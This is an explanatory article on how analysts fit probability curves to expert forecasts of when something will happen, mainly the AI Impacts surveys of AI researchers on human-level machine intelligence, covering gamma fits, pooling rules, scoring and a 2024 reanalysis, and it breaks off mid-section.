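# Fitting probability distributions to expert forecasts of when something will happen: purposes and risks

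## What timeline surveys ask, and why analysts fit curves to the answers

A timeline survey asks experts when some future event will happen. Such surveys about artificial intelligence date back to 1972, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 on the arrival of human-level machines alone in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Many surveys now collect two or three dates from each expert, with a probability for each date, because a single year leaves out too much. An expert who thinks the event is about as likely as not by 2045, for example, may still give it a real chance by 2030. Analysts then draw a smooth probability curve through or near the answers, and the years quoted in newspapers and policy papers often come from that curve.

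The best-known series of timeline surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Its milestones include high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anybody deploys it.

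### Three marks on a graph

An example respondent thinks HLMI is 10% likely within 5 years, 50% likely within 20 and 90% likely within 50. These are the median answers to three questions in the 2023 survey, as tabulated in Adamczewski's reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The respondent is therefore a composite, though a believable one. Counted from 2023, the answers correspond to 2028, 2043 and 2073.

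```
100% |
 90% |                                                 x
 80% |
 70% |
 60% |
 50% |                   x
 40% |
 30% |
 20% |
 10% |    x
  0% +---------+---------+---------+---------+---------+
   2023      2033      2043      2053      2063      2073
```

The respondent presumably has some opinion about the other years too. A cumulative distribution function, or CDF, would record all of it by giving the probability that the event has happened by each year. A CDF can rise or stay level but never fall, since whatever has happened by 2043 has also happened by 2044. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave answers that broke this rule, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. The same curve also gives quantiles, which are the years at which it reaches given probabilities. Here the 10% quantile is 2028, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 2043.

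To draw the curve, an analyst usually picks a parametric family: a set of curves of one mathematical form, told apart by a few adjustable numbers. The gamma, Weibull and lognormal families each have two, roughly a scale (how far off the event is) and a shape (how spread out the dates are). Fitting means choosing those numbers so that the curve comes close to the marks. A loss function measures the mismatch, and a common choice is the sum of the squared vertical gaps:

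$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \left(p_i - F(t_i;\theta)\right)^2$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of years in the $i$-th answer, $p_i$ is the probability paired with it, and $F(t_i;\theta)$ is the height of the curve at that date when its adjustable numbers are $\theta$. The computer adjusts $\theta$ to make $L$ as small as possible. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) cites earlier work that calls this kind of least-squares matching the most common way to fit a distribution to quantiles. It also warns that formal statistical methods for the job are lacking, so conclusions from such fits carry no statement of statistical certainty. Unlike the data in ordinary curve fitting, three answers from one person are not a random sample, and the remaining gaps between the curve and the answers do not measure an error that more data would shrink.

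A curve with two parameters can match two of the respondent's answers exactly but may miss a third. A lognormal curve fitted to the 50% and 90% points gives a probability under 3% at five years, where the respondent said 10%. A Weibull curve fitted to the same two points gives about 11%, which is close only because this respondent's answers happen to suit the Weibull shape.

Reading the curve between the marks is called interpolation, and the choice of curve affects the result a little. For 2053, a straight line between the neighbouring marks gives 63%, the Weibull 69% and the lognormal 71%. Reading the curve past the outermost marks is called extrapolation, and no answers constrain the curve there. The very early and very late ends of the curve are called the tails. The Weibull gives about a 1 in 300 chance that HLMI will still not have arrived by 2123, and the lognormal about 1 in 80, although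 both match the respondent's answers for 2043 and 2073 exactly.

### Fixed probabilities and fixed years

The composite respondent answered the fixed-probabilities form of the question, which asks in how many years HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The fixed-years form asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other milestones, the longest period was 50 years. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it for consistency.) Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to each form, and each person kept the same form throughout. On a graph of everybody's answers, those from the fixed-probabilities form lie on three horizontal lines and those from the fixed-years form on three vertical ones.

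Adamczewski's figures for HLMI in 2023, before any fitting, look like this:

| Question | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 41.2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until 50% likely | 1,310 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until 90% likely | 457,000 | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 18.3% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Probability within 20 years | 34.7% | 4% | 30% | 75% |
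| Probability within 40 years | 54.6% | 10% | 50% | 95% |

In the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, the median respondent gave a 50% chance at 20 years, while in the fixed-years half the median respondent gave 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so the wording must account for most of the gap. After fitting, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years for the fixed-probabilities half and 34 for the fixed-years half. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in their 2019 survey, where fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts.

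### What the raw answers can show

An analyst can report much of what a survey finds without fitting a curve. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups a fixed-probabilities question: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. Of about 550 people, 170 replied. The survey defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than AI Impacts later set. For each of 10%, 50% and 90%, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

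Müller and Bostrom reported that the median year over all respondents was 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The median for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 to 2050 across the four groups, so they summarized the results as an even chance around 2040–2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. A median is easy to defend because it is just the middle answer, and calculating it requires no assumption about the shape of any respondent's probability distribution.

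Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the averages. Only 7 people ticked "never" for the 50% year, but 28 (16.5%) did for the 90% year. These answers could have been included in a median by ranking them after every dated answer, and the 90% year would then probably have been later than 2075.

A few very late answers distort means much more than medians. The mean 50% year in the same poll was 2081, forty-one years after the median, and the mean 90% year was 2183. Respondents can't name a date before the present, so no early answer can offset a few people who pick the year 4000. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had no ceiling at 5000, and its mean 50% year for HLMI was 1,310 years away, while the median was 20 years away. About 860 of the 1,714 people who got the HLMI question answered in that form, so a single answer of "a million years" would add more than a thousand years to the mean.

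The mean of 457,000 years for a 90% probability looks like a result of how the data were entered. When people typed "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues recorded 100,000,000 years, and four such entries in a group of that size would produce almost exactly the reported mean. Their published results do not average raw years, and they found that those results changed little when they used a different number. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because no answer can exceed 100%. At 20 years, for example, the mean probability is 34.7% and the median is 30%.

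Some surveys still report the median answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster, someone chosen for a strong forecasting record, says 2028, and the median member of the public says 2037.

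### What a full curve is for

Adamczewski criticizes how earlier analysts fitted the AI Impacts data, but he still thinks several tasks require a curve. He also concedes that the raw answers may be better to look at for a single question asked in a single form.

The simplest use of a fitted curve is to estimate the probability for a date the survey didn't ask about. For HLMI, the 2023 fixed-years form covered only 2033, 2043 and 2063, so a ministry planning for 2050 has to interpolate between the answers for 2043 and 2063.

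The same gap makes it hard to compare surveys. "In 20 years" meant 2036 to a respondent in 2016 and 2043 to one in 2023, and the fixed-years forms for HLMI in those two surveys have no calendar date in common. An analyst who fits a curve to each survey can compare the probabilities for 2040, or the years in which the curves reach 50%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the 50% years for HLMI as 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

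Small movements in such a series mean very little. Grace and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 round, a year different from the earlier figure, because of minor changes to the code and data cleaning. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 for the 2016 round by combining the same respondents' answers in another way. A drop of twelve or thirteen years in one round is much larger than the differences these choices produce.

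Fitting curves also lets analysts combine answers to the two question forms. An analyst cannot average "30% likely" with "20 years", but can average the curves fitted to each person's answers, because they share the same axes. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight, which turned 17 years and 34 years into a single headline date of 2047, 24 years away. A reader who sees only that date cannot tell that the two wordings produced very different answers.

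People also answer in round numbers. Nearly every figure for years in the table above is a 2, a 5 or a multiple of ten. If a slight majority answers "20 years" or more in one survey and a slight majority answers "10 years" or less in the next, the median halves even though few people have changed their minds. Fitting curves makes this jump smaller by spreading each answer over the neighbouring years. It is hard to know whether the result is closer to what people believe, because some of them may have meant exactly 20.

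Zhang and colleagues add that a curve helps with scoring forecasts later. Suppose someone gave an event a high probability of happening by 7 July 2020 and it happened on 14 July. The forecast looks bad if it is scored only on the 7 July date, though most people would call it close. A curve gives a probability for every date, so the score can reflect how close the forecast was.

The most ambitious use of fitted curves is extrapolation. In the 2023 survey, the 50% year for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2116, more than forty years after 2073, the last date in the fixed-years form. For many respondents who answered that form, the forecast beyond 2073 therefore came from the family of curves.

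Finally, other models need complete distributions as inputs. A simulation draws thousands of random values, and three quantiles alone don't specify how to draw them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) fits distributions to the quantiles that experts report for each risk factor, then samples from them in a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. In a medical example, *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), experts gave a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for each unknown probability. The analysts fitted a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1, and drew 200,000 values for each output. They tried two ways of fitting and reported results from both, reasoning that the final answer should include uncertainty about the fit. Reporting both takes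 little extra work and shows how the fitting affects the results.

### What the analyst adds

Infinitely many rising curves pass through three points, so the one an analyst fits partly reflects the analyst's own choices. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had no chance to object to those choices because, as Adamczewski points out, they typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curve later fitted to their answers.

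A fitted curve can contradict the respondent, as when a two-parameter curve misses one of three stated answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) departs from its analysis plan and drops the gamma family to get curves consistent with each person's answers. A fitted curve can also add claims the respondent didn't make. Every gamma curve eventually climbs towards 100%, but Zhang and colleagues note that a respondent may well think there is some chance that HLMI never comes. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 28 people said so by ticking "never" beside 90%, an answer that a gamma curve cannot represent.

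### One curve each, or one curve for the group

To publish one curve for a whole survey, an analyst chooses a family of distributions to fit to each person's answers and a rule for combining the fitted distributions. These choices are separate, though readers often confuse them. For example, *bayprior* (2026), a package for turning expert judgement into distributions, lets the user swap a normal for a gamma or a Weibull without otherwise changing the commands, and choose the pooling rule in another step.

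The combining rule can matter far more than the family. Suppose one expert expects an event in about 10 years and another in about 40, and each holds a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years. A common rule, the linear pool, averages their probabilities at each date. If $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of expert $k$, $w_k$ the expert's weight, and $m$ the mean of the pool, the formula in *bayprior* rearranges to

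$$\text{variance} = \sum_k w_k s_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (m_k - m)^2$$

The first sum is the experts' own uncertainty (25) and the second is their disagreement (225). The pool has a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of nearly 16, and disagreement accounts for nine tenths of its variance. An analyst who instead averages the two experts' years at each probability gets a bell curve centered on 25 years with a standard deviation of 5. The pool is about three times as wide as this curve, even though both methods use the same answers and the same family of distributions.

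Zhang and colleagues compared ways of combining real survey answers. They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, then combined the curves either by averaging their probabilities or by taking the median of their parameters. As a check, they also used LOESS, a local smoother that doesn't assume a family of distributions. The two gamma methods gave nearly the same year for the group reaching 50%, but the median-parameters curve was steeper than the other two, so it gave lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for late dates.

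Combining respondents' curves also changes what "median" means. Müller and Bostrom's median was the middle respondent's year. In the first AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it is the year at which the average of all respondents' gamma curves reaches 50%, and the 2023 round's 2047 is the same kind of median. The middle raw answer in that round was 2043 in one question form, while in the other the median respondent reached 50% at 2063. Policy writing does not always make this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), quotes 2047 and 2116 as the survey's median estimates, and a reader could easily suppose that half the researchers had named an earlier year.

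Analysts can also skip the individual curves and fit a single curve to the pooled answers. Each person gives only three answers, and some people's answers suit no standard family of distributions, whereas several hundred people's answers together form a fairly clear shape. One fit is also quicker to run and check than hundreds. If the reader only wants to know where the group stands, individual curves may seem unnecessary. The graph of the composite respondent shows pooled data of this kind, since its marks are medians over everyone in the fixed-probabilities half. The Weibull curve through those marks would pass for a respectable summary of the survey.

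A curve through the three medians would not show how much the experts disagreed. For the 50% question, the 15th percentile answer was 7 years and the 85th was 50, but the curve would look the same if everyone had answered 20. Fitting one curve to all the individual answers keeps some of the spread but can assign it to the wrong years. For the two experts above, the average of their separate curves gives about a 2% chance that the event happens 20 to 30 years from now, because neither expert thinks it is likely then. A single bell curve with the same mean and variance as that average gives about 25%.

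*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity risk, recovers a beta curve for each of eight experts from a median and a 90th percentile. It keeps the mixture of the eight curves so as not to average the disagreement away. The mixture can therefore have two humps where experts form two camps. But it would look the same if every expert believed the two-humped curve, so readers need to see the individual curves plotted beside it to tell disagreement between experts from uncertainty they all share.

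## The AI Impacts surveys: one gamma curve for each respondent

The dates AI Impacts published from its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys come from averaging gamma curves, one for each respondent. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts called the result "a complicated aggregate forecast". An example with one or two respondents is enough to show how the method works.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

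| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Responses | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two conferences in 2015 | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences in 2021 | 738 (17%) | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Authors at six venues in 2023 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 |

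The two original conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, are leading venues for machine learning. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues and paid each participant $50, after a paid pilot group had responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid one. According to Portfolio, the team analysed only 1,580 of the 2,052 responses from 2024, because it had invited some of the others by mistake. AI Impacts therefore titled its results page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

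The response rate has halved since 2016, although surveys sent to more people usually get lower rates. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents from 2023. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts, so the shortage of senior people probably has little effect on the forecast dates. Portfolio also reports the 2024 team's concern that companies at the frontier of AI publish less than they used to, so a survey of published authors probably reaches too few of their researchers. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

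Nobody answered every question. The HLMI question got 259 answers in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts exclude the chance that a war or another disaster stops research. This makes a curve that climbs to 100% a little easier to defend.

The sources differ on which years the 2016 survey asked about. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists 10, 25 and 50 years for the fixed-years form, while Grace and colleagues give 20 instead of 25 and trace the 40-year question for HLMI back to the earlier surveys. The 25 is probably an error in the write-up. If the analysts had entered 25 where respondents read 20, they would have stretched half of the curves.

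### The gamma distribution

A gamma distribution describes a waiting time that can be any positive number of years. Its density, which measures how much probability falls around each date $t$, depends on a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$:

$$f(t;k,\theta) = \frac{t^{\,k-1}\,e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

The term $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The CDF is the area under the density up to a given date:

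$$F(t;k,\theta) = \int_0^t f(s;k,\theta)\,ds$$

The scale $\theta$ is measured in years, like the answers, and doubling it doubles every quantile. The mean waiting time is $k\theta$ and the standard deviation is the mean divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so a larger shape $k$ makes the spread of dates smaller relative to the mean wait.

The shape also controls the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. With a shape of 1, the hazard rate is constant. With a larger shape it rises from zero towards $1/\theta$, and with a smaller one it falls from a very high value towards $1/\theta$. A gamma hazard rate cannot rise for a few decades and then fall. A gamma curve therefore cannot represent the fairly natural opinion that HLMI becomes more likely each year for a while, but that if it hasn't arrived by 2080, the problem must be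 much harder than it looked.

When its shape is a whole number, a gamma distribution can describe the total wait for that many events in sequence. If HLMI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each has a constant hazard rate and takes 10 years on average, the total wait follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 10. This would be a good reason to choose the gamma, but the survey team never offered it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* states the choice without defending it, and Adamczewski found no stated reason when he reanalysed the data. The team may have chosen the gamma for convenience, because it excludes dates in the past, has only two parameters to fit, and is available in standard statistical software, but the Weibull and the lognormal share these advantages.

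### Fitting one respondent

The composite respondent's answers (10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50) suit a gamma curve well. The computer adjusts the shape and the scale until the sum of squared gaps stops shrinking, and three sets of values show the progress:

| Shape | Scale (years) | Height at 5 years | At 20 years | At 50 years | Sum of squared gaps (in squared percentage points) |
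|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 82.3% | 94 |
| 1.5 | 16.9 | 10.2% | 50.0% | 88.4% | 2.5 |
| 1.59 | 15.6 | 9.5% | 50.4% | 89.5% | 0.7 |

A shape of 1 spreads the dates too widely, putting too much probability in the first five years and too little by the fiftieth. A shape of 1.5 fits well, and a computer search would settle on about 1.59. The final curve misses each answer by about half a percentage point, far less than the imprecision of the answers, which are all round numbers.

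The fit measures gaps in probability, even though this respondent gave years. With a shape of 1, the curve is 8 percentage points below the respondent's 90% at 50 years, and it doesn't reach 90% until 66 years, 16 years later than the respondent said. Minimizing the squared gaps in years instead would give most of the weight to the latest dates, where people are probably least sure of their answers.

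Measuring gaps in probability also means that the placeholder for "never" hardly matters. Suppose someone answers 5 years, 20 years and "never", and the analyst enters 100,000,000 years for the last. A gamma curve through the first two answers will have reached practically 100% by then, so it misses the stated 90% by 10 points. A placeholder of one million years would give the same error, which is the only reason the fit is stable.

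Grace and colleagues cleaned up some answers before fitting the curves. When people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, the researchers subtracted 2023. They changed "<20" to 20 and dropped other non-numerical answers if the meaning wasn't clear.

Between the marks, the final curve gives plausible values. Beyond them, it gives about a 1 in 170 chance that HLMI has not arrived after 100 years. For the same respondent, the Weibull gives 1 in 300 and the lognormal 1 in 80. The gamma curve's hazard rate is about 3% a year after 5 years, 4.7% after 20 and 5.5% after 50, and it never exceeds 6.4%. All of the curve's values follow from the respondent's three numbers and the analyst's choice of a gamma distribution.

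### Averaging the curves

With a curve for everybody, the analyst averages the heights at each year:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F(t;k_j,\theta_j)$$

Here $k_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the numbers fitted to respondent $j$, and $n$ is the number of respondents. This average is the linear pool with equal weights, and it generally isn't a gamma curve.

An example with two respondents shows what it does. The first is the composite respondent above. The second is another composite, with the median answers from the half of the 2023 sample that received the fixed-years form: 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The closest gamma curve for the second respondent has a shape of about 1.29 and a scale of about 39.9 years, and it differs from the answers by up to 3 percentage points.

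| Years after 2023 | Fixed-probabilities respondent | Fixed-years respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8% | 12.6% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 50.4% | 26.9% | 38.7% |
| 27 | 64.6% | 36.2% | 50.4% |
| 40 | 81.9% | 51.1% | 66.5% |

The average curve reaches 50% just before 27 years. The two respondents' own curves reach 50% at about 20 and 39 years, and the midpoint of those dates is more than 29 years. The average reaches 50% before that midpoint because the earlier respondent's curve is steeper. At 29 years, the earlier respondent's curve is 18 points above 50%, while the later respondent's is only 11 points below. The same thing happened in the full 2023 survey, where the combined curve reached 50% at 24 years, slightly before the midpoint of the two halves' dates of 17 and 34 years.

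*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also gives a 95% confidence band for the average curve, calculated with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the survey. The computer draws respondents at random from the real sample, allowing repeats, and averages their curves. It does this 10,000 times, and the band contains the middle 95% of the results for each year. The band shows how much the average might change with a different set of researchers from the same population. It doesn't account for any error that comes from using the gamma, because all 10,000 averages use gamma curves. Respondents disagreed as widely in the 2023 survey as in the 2022 one, but the 2023 survey's band is narrower, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample.

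### From the curves to 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042

For the headline dates, the team needed curves to combine the two question forms and to fill in the years the fixed-years form skipped. How much the curves had to fill in depends on the date. The 2047 result lies 24 years after the survey, between the 20-year and 40-year questions. Any rising curve that passes through a respondent's answers must lie between that person's 20-year and 40-year answers at 24 years. Those answers averaged 34.7% and 54.6%. A straight line between the averages gives about 39% at 24 years, and a curve would have to bend sharply to give a very different figure. This fits with Adamczewski's finding that the aggregate hardly changes when the curves do.

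The 2022 result, at 37 or 38 years, is also within the range of the questions, and so is the 18-year result from 2024 if AI Impacts kept the same form. The combined curve from 2016 reached 50% at 45 years, in 2061. This was a slight extrapolation for everyone who answered that form if the last question was about 40 years, as the later papers imply, but an interpolation if it was about 50 years, according to the 2016 paper.

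The published 10% dates depend much more on the gamma curve. They are 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The last is only 4 years after the survey, but the fixed-years form, which half the sample received, asked about nothing earlier than 10 years. For those respondents, the probability by 2027 comes entirely from the fitted curve. If someone gave a 20% chance within 10 years, a gamma with shape 1 implies 8.5% within 4 years, while a gamma with shape 2 implies 4.4%. Which shape fits better depends on the person's other two answers, which concern dates decades later.

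Grace and colleagues quote the 10% date beside the 50% date in their paper's summary, without indicating that the 10% date is less well supported. A reader who wants an early date could instead use the answers from the fixed-probabilities half of the respondents. Their median answer for the 10% point was 5 years, which didn't depend on a fitted curve.

The large fall in the headline date between 2022 and 2023 doesn't depend on the curves either. Grace and colleagues tested it using only the answers to the fixed-probabilities form, where people typed in their own 50% year. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers. The trimmed average fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), close to the headline fall of 13 years. Two such different methods would be unlikely to give such similar results if the gamma curves had produced the drop.

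Another check came from a separate question, in which respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues projected each person's rate forward, ignoring any acceleration, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. That is not far from 24 years, although it concerns single areas of AI rather than every task at once.

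Comparisons between rounds are easy to misread because the surveys count years from the day of asking. AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that the HLMI timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. The wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. Portfolio similarly says that the horizon shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those 27 years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier.

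The 2016 paper also gives a second date for its experts' prediction, 2057, in a comparison with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh. This is four years earlier than the 2061 that follows from the paper's main result, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps the comparison uses the middle respondent's date because Walsh's figures are medians.

It is less certain how AI Impacts arrived at 2042. Portfolio gives the year without describing any fitting, so comparing it with 2047 assumes that the method stayed the same. It may well have, since the series is valuable because it repeats the same questions and calculations. But AI Impacts published Adamczewski's criticism of the gamma fits in the same month as it ran the survey, so it could have changed the method. If it did, part of the five-year drop might come from that change.

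### Other results that came from the same curves

The surveys used the same method for milestones narrower than HLMI, such as folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker. There were 32 of these in 2016 and 39 by 2023. In 2023, each respondent gave three answers for each of four tasks, so each task received about 250 sets of answers. Charts of the results show a dot where the average curve reaches 50% and a bar from 25% to 75%.

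The team also used fitted curves to compare groups of respondents. In 2016, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while North Americans gave it the same chance within 74. Each region included people who had answered different forms, so comparing raw answers would have split already small groups in two. The team then ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's median date to estimate the effects of several characteristics at once. Half of the respondents had not stated a median date, so the team took theirs from the fitted curves. The gap between Asia and North America was highly significant, and the fixed-probabilities form was again associated with earlier dates ($p = 0.044$). In 2023 the Asian respondents still gave earlier dates, but the gap had shrunk to 11 years.

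A single respondent's fitted median can be a long extrapolation. Someone who thinks HLMI is 5% likely within 40 years gets a median date far beyond any the survey mentioned, and that date counts as much in the regression as one the person typed in. Taking logarithms reduces the effect, as does the team's use of robust regression, which gives less weight to outliers. Averaging the curves avoids the problem at the dates the survey asked about, because that person contributes a low probability there.

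Zhang and colleagues used the same method for their 2019 survey, which went to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors and drew 524 participants. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had also worked on the 2016 survey, so the reuse of the method isn't independent support for the gamma distribution.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Respondents in 2016 gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being reached within ten years, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that these would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". But the earliest date in the fixed-years form was ten years away, in the middle of 2026. Anyone who wanted to score all the forecasts before then had to use an assumed curve to get a probability for an earlier date.

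The Brier score is a common score for this purpose. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose two respondents in 2016 both thought a milestone was 50% likely within 10 years. The first gave it a 75% chance within 20 years and 97% within 50, while the second gave it 90% within 20 years and nearly 100% within 50. Neither gave a probability for 2021.

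The gamma curve for the first respondent has a shape of about 1 and gives a 29% chance that the milestone arrives by 2021. The second respondent's curve has a shape of about 3 and gives 15%. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.72 if the milestone arrived by 2021, and 0.09 and 0.02 if it didn't. The two may have agreed entirely about 2021, but their scores differ because of their answers for 2036 and 2066. A straight line from zero to the 10-year answer would give both of them 25% and the same score.

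Neither way of filling the gap is obviously right. The gamma curve is fitted to all three answers, and someone who thinks a milestone is nearly certain within 20 years may well have a narrower range of dates in mind, with less chance of a very early arrival. A scorer could try several families of curves and check whether the conclusions change. If experts look well calibrated with one family and overconfident with another, the survey answers aren't enough to tell whether they are overconfident.

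Scorers can now check some of the forecasts without fitting curves. The ten-year dates passed in mid-2026, so the fixed-years answers for that date can be compared directly with events. The fixed-probabilities answers can be tested in a similar way as the years respondents named go by. If the forecasts are well calibrated, then across many milestones, about one in ten should have happened by the year respondents marked as 10% likely.

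Someone still has to decide when each milestone was met, and this may be harder than choosing a curve. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI had already done them. One task was to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, which the 2016 respondents had expected in 3 years. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts with those from later rounds for 18 tasks, and 15 had moved to later dates. Respondents may have learned that the tasks were harder than they seemed, or may not have known what AI systems could already do.

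## The 2024 reanalysis: poor individual fits, a nearly unchanged aggregate

Adamczewski compared each respondent's gamma curve with the answers that person gave in 2023. Many of the curves fit poorly. He then replaced them with better-fitting ones and was surprised that the combined curve barely changed.

Adamczewski wrote new code because the earlier analysis ran on notebooks whose cells someone had to execute by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced his report in December 2024 and recommended it to anyone who collects or presents experts' estimates. He writes that AI Impacts plans to use the code for later rounds. But the code can still fit gamma curves and average them, so this doesn't settle how the team arrived at 2042.

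### Two adjustable numbers, three answers

Changing a gamma curve's scale multiplies all its dates by the same factor, so the ratio between any two dates depends on the shape alone:

| Shape | 50% date ÷ 10% date | 90% date ÷ 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

To match a respondent's 10% and 50% dates, an analyst must pick the shape that gives the right ratio between them, then the scale that puts the median in the right year. The shape also sets the ratio between the 50% and 90% dates, so the analyst can't adjust the 90% date separately.

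The composite respondent from the earlier sections answered 5, 20 and 50 years, with ratios of 4 and 2.5. These ratios almost exactly match the row for a shape of 1.5, which is why the gamma fitted so well. If the last answer had been 150 years instead of 50, the ratios would have been 4 and 7.5, and no gamma curve has both. A second ratio of 7.5 would require a shape below 0.5, which would put the 50% date more than 28 times as far away as the 10% date.

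Such an answer makes sense. Someone may think HLMI will probably come within a few decades, but that if it doesn't, the obstacle could last a century or more. Other two-parameter families have the same limitation, though they fit different respondents well.

### Nine respondents, from acceptable to very poor

Adamczewski plots nine examples from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample to represent the worse half of the fits. He calls the first, which is the median fit, acceptable. Further down the ranking, the curve passes close to two of the answers and well away from the third. One of the middle examples is wrong by a factor of two in odds at its worst point. By the 84th percentile the factor is 13, and in the last two examples the curve goes exactly through two answers and misses the third.

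Each of these bad fits misses either the 10% or the 90% date, but not the 50% date. He finds similar problems in the fixed-years half.

He ranked all the fits by log loss, a measure of mismatch, and took the nine examples from along that ranking rather than picking them by hand. Log loss is the measure he recommends, but the survey team had fitted the curves by squared error, so the examples show the fits that look worst by his preferred measure. Ranking by squared error would have put some other fits at the bottom, though a curve that misses a stated 90% by ten percentage points is a poor fit on either measure.

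### From 9 to 1 to 7,000 to 1

In one of the two most extreme examples, a respondent thinks a milestone is 90% likely within 150 years, but the gamma curve gives 99.98%. On an ordinary graph, this ten-point gap might not worry a reader much.

The difference looks much larger in odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 99.98% means odds of about 5,000 to 1, which is about 555 times higher. Adamczewski reports a ratio of 777, which requires a fitted value nearer 99.986%, or about 7,000 to 1, so he seems to have truncated the percentage when he printed it. With either ratio, the respondent gave the milestone a 1 in 10 chance of taking longer than 150 years, while the fitted curve implies a chance of 1 in several thousand.

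He illustrates the size of the error with a 50% forecast. Multiplying its odds by 777 would raise it to above 99.8%, which would not be a fair summary of "50%". Even the factor of 13 at the 84th percentile would raise it to 93%.

### Squared error and log loss

Adamczewski blames the loss function for the ignored answers, because squared error counts a gap of five points the same at 50% as at 99%. He recommends log loss, also called cross-entropy:

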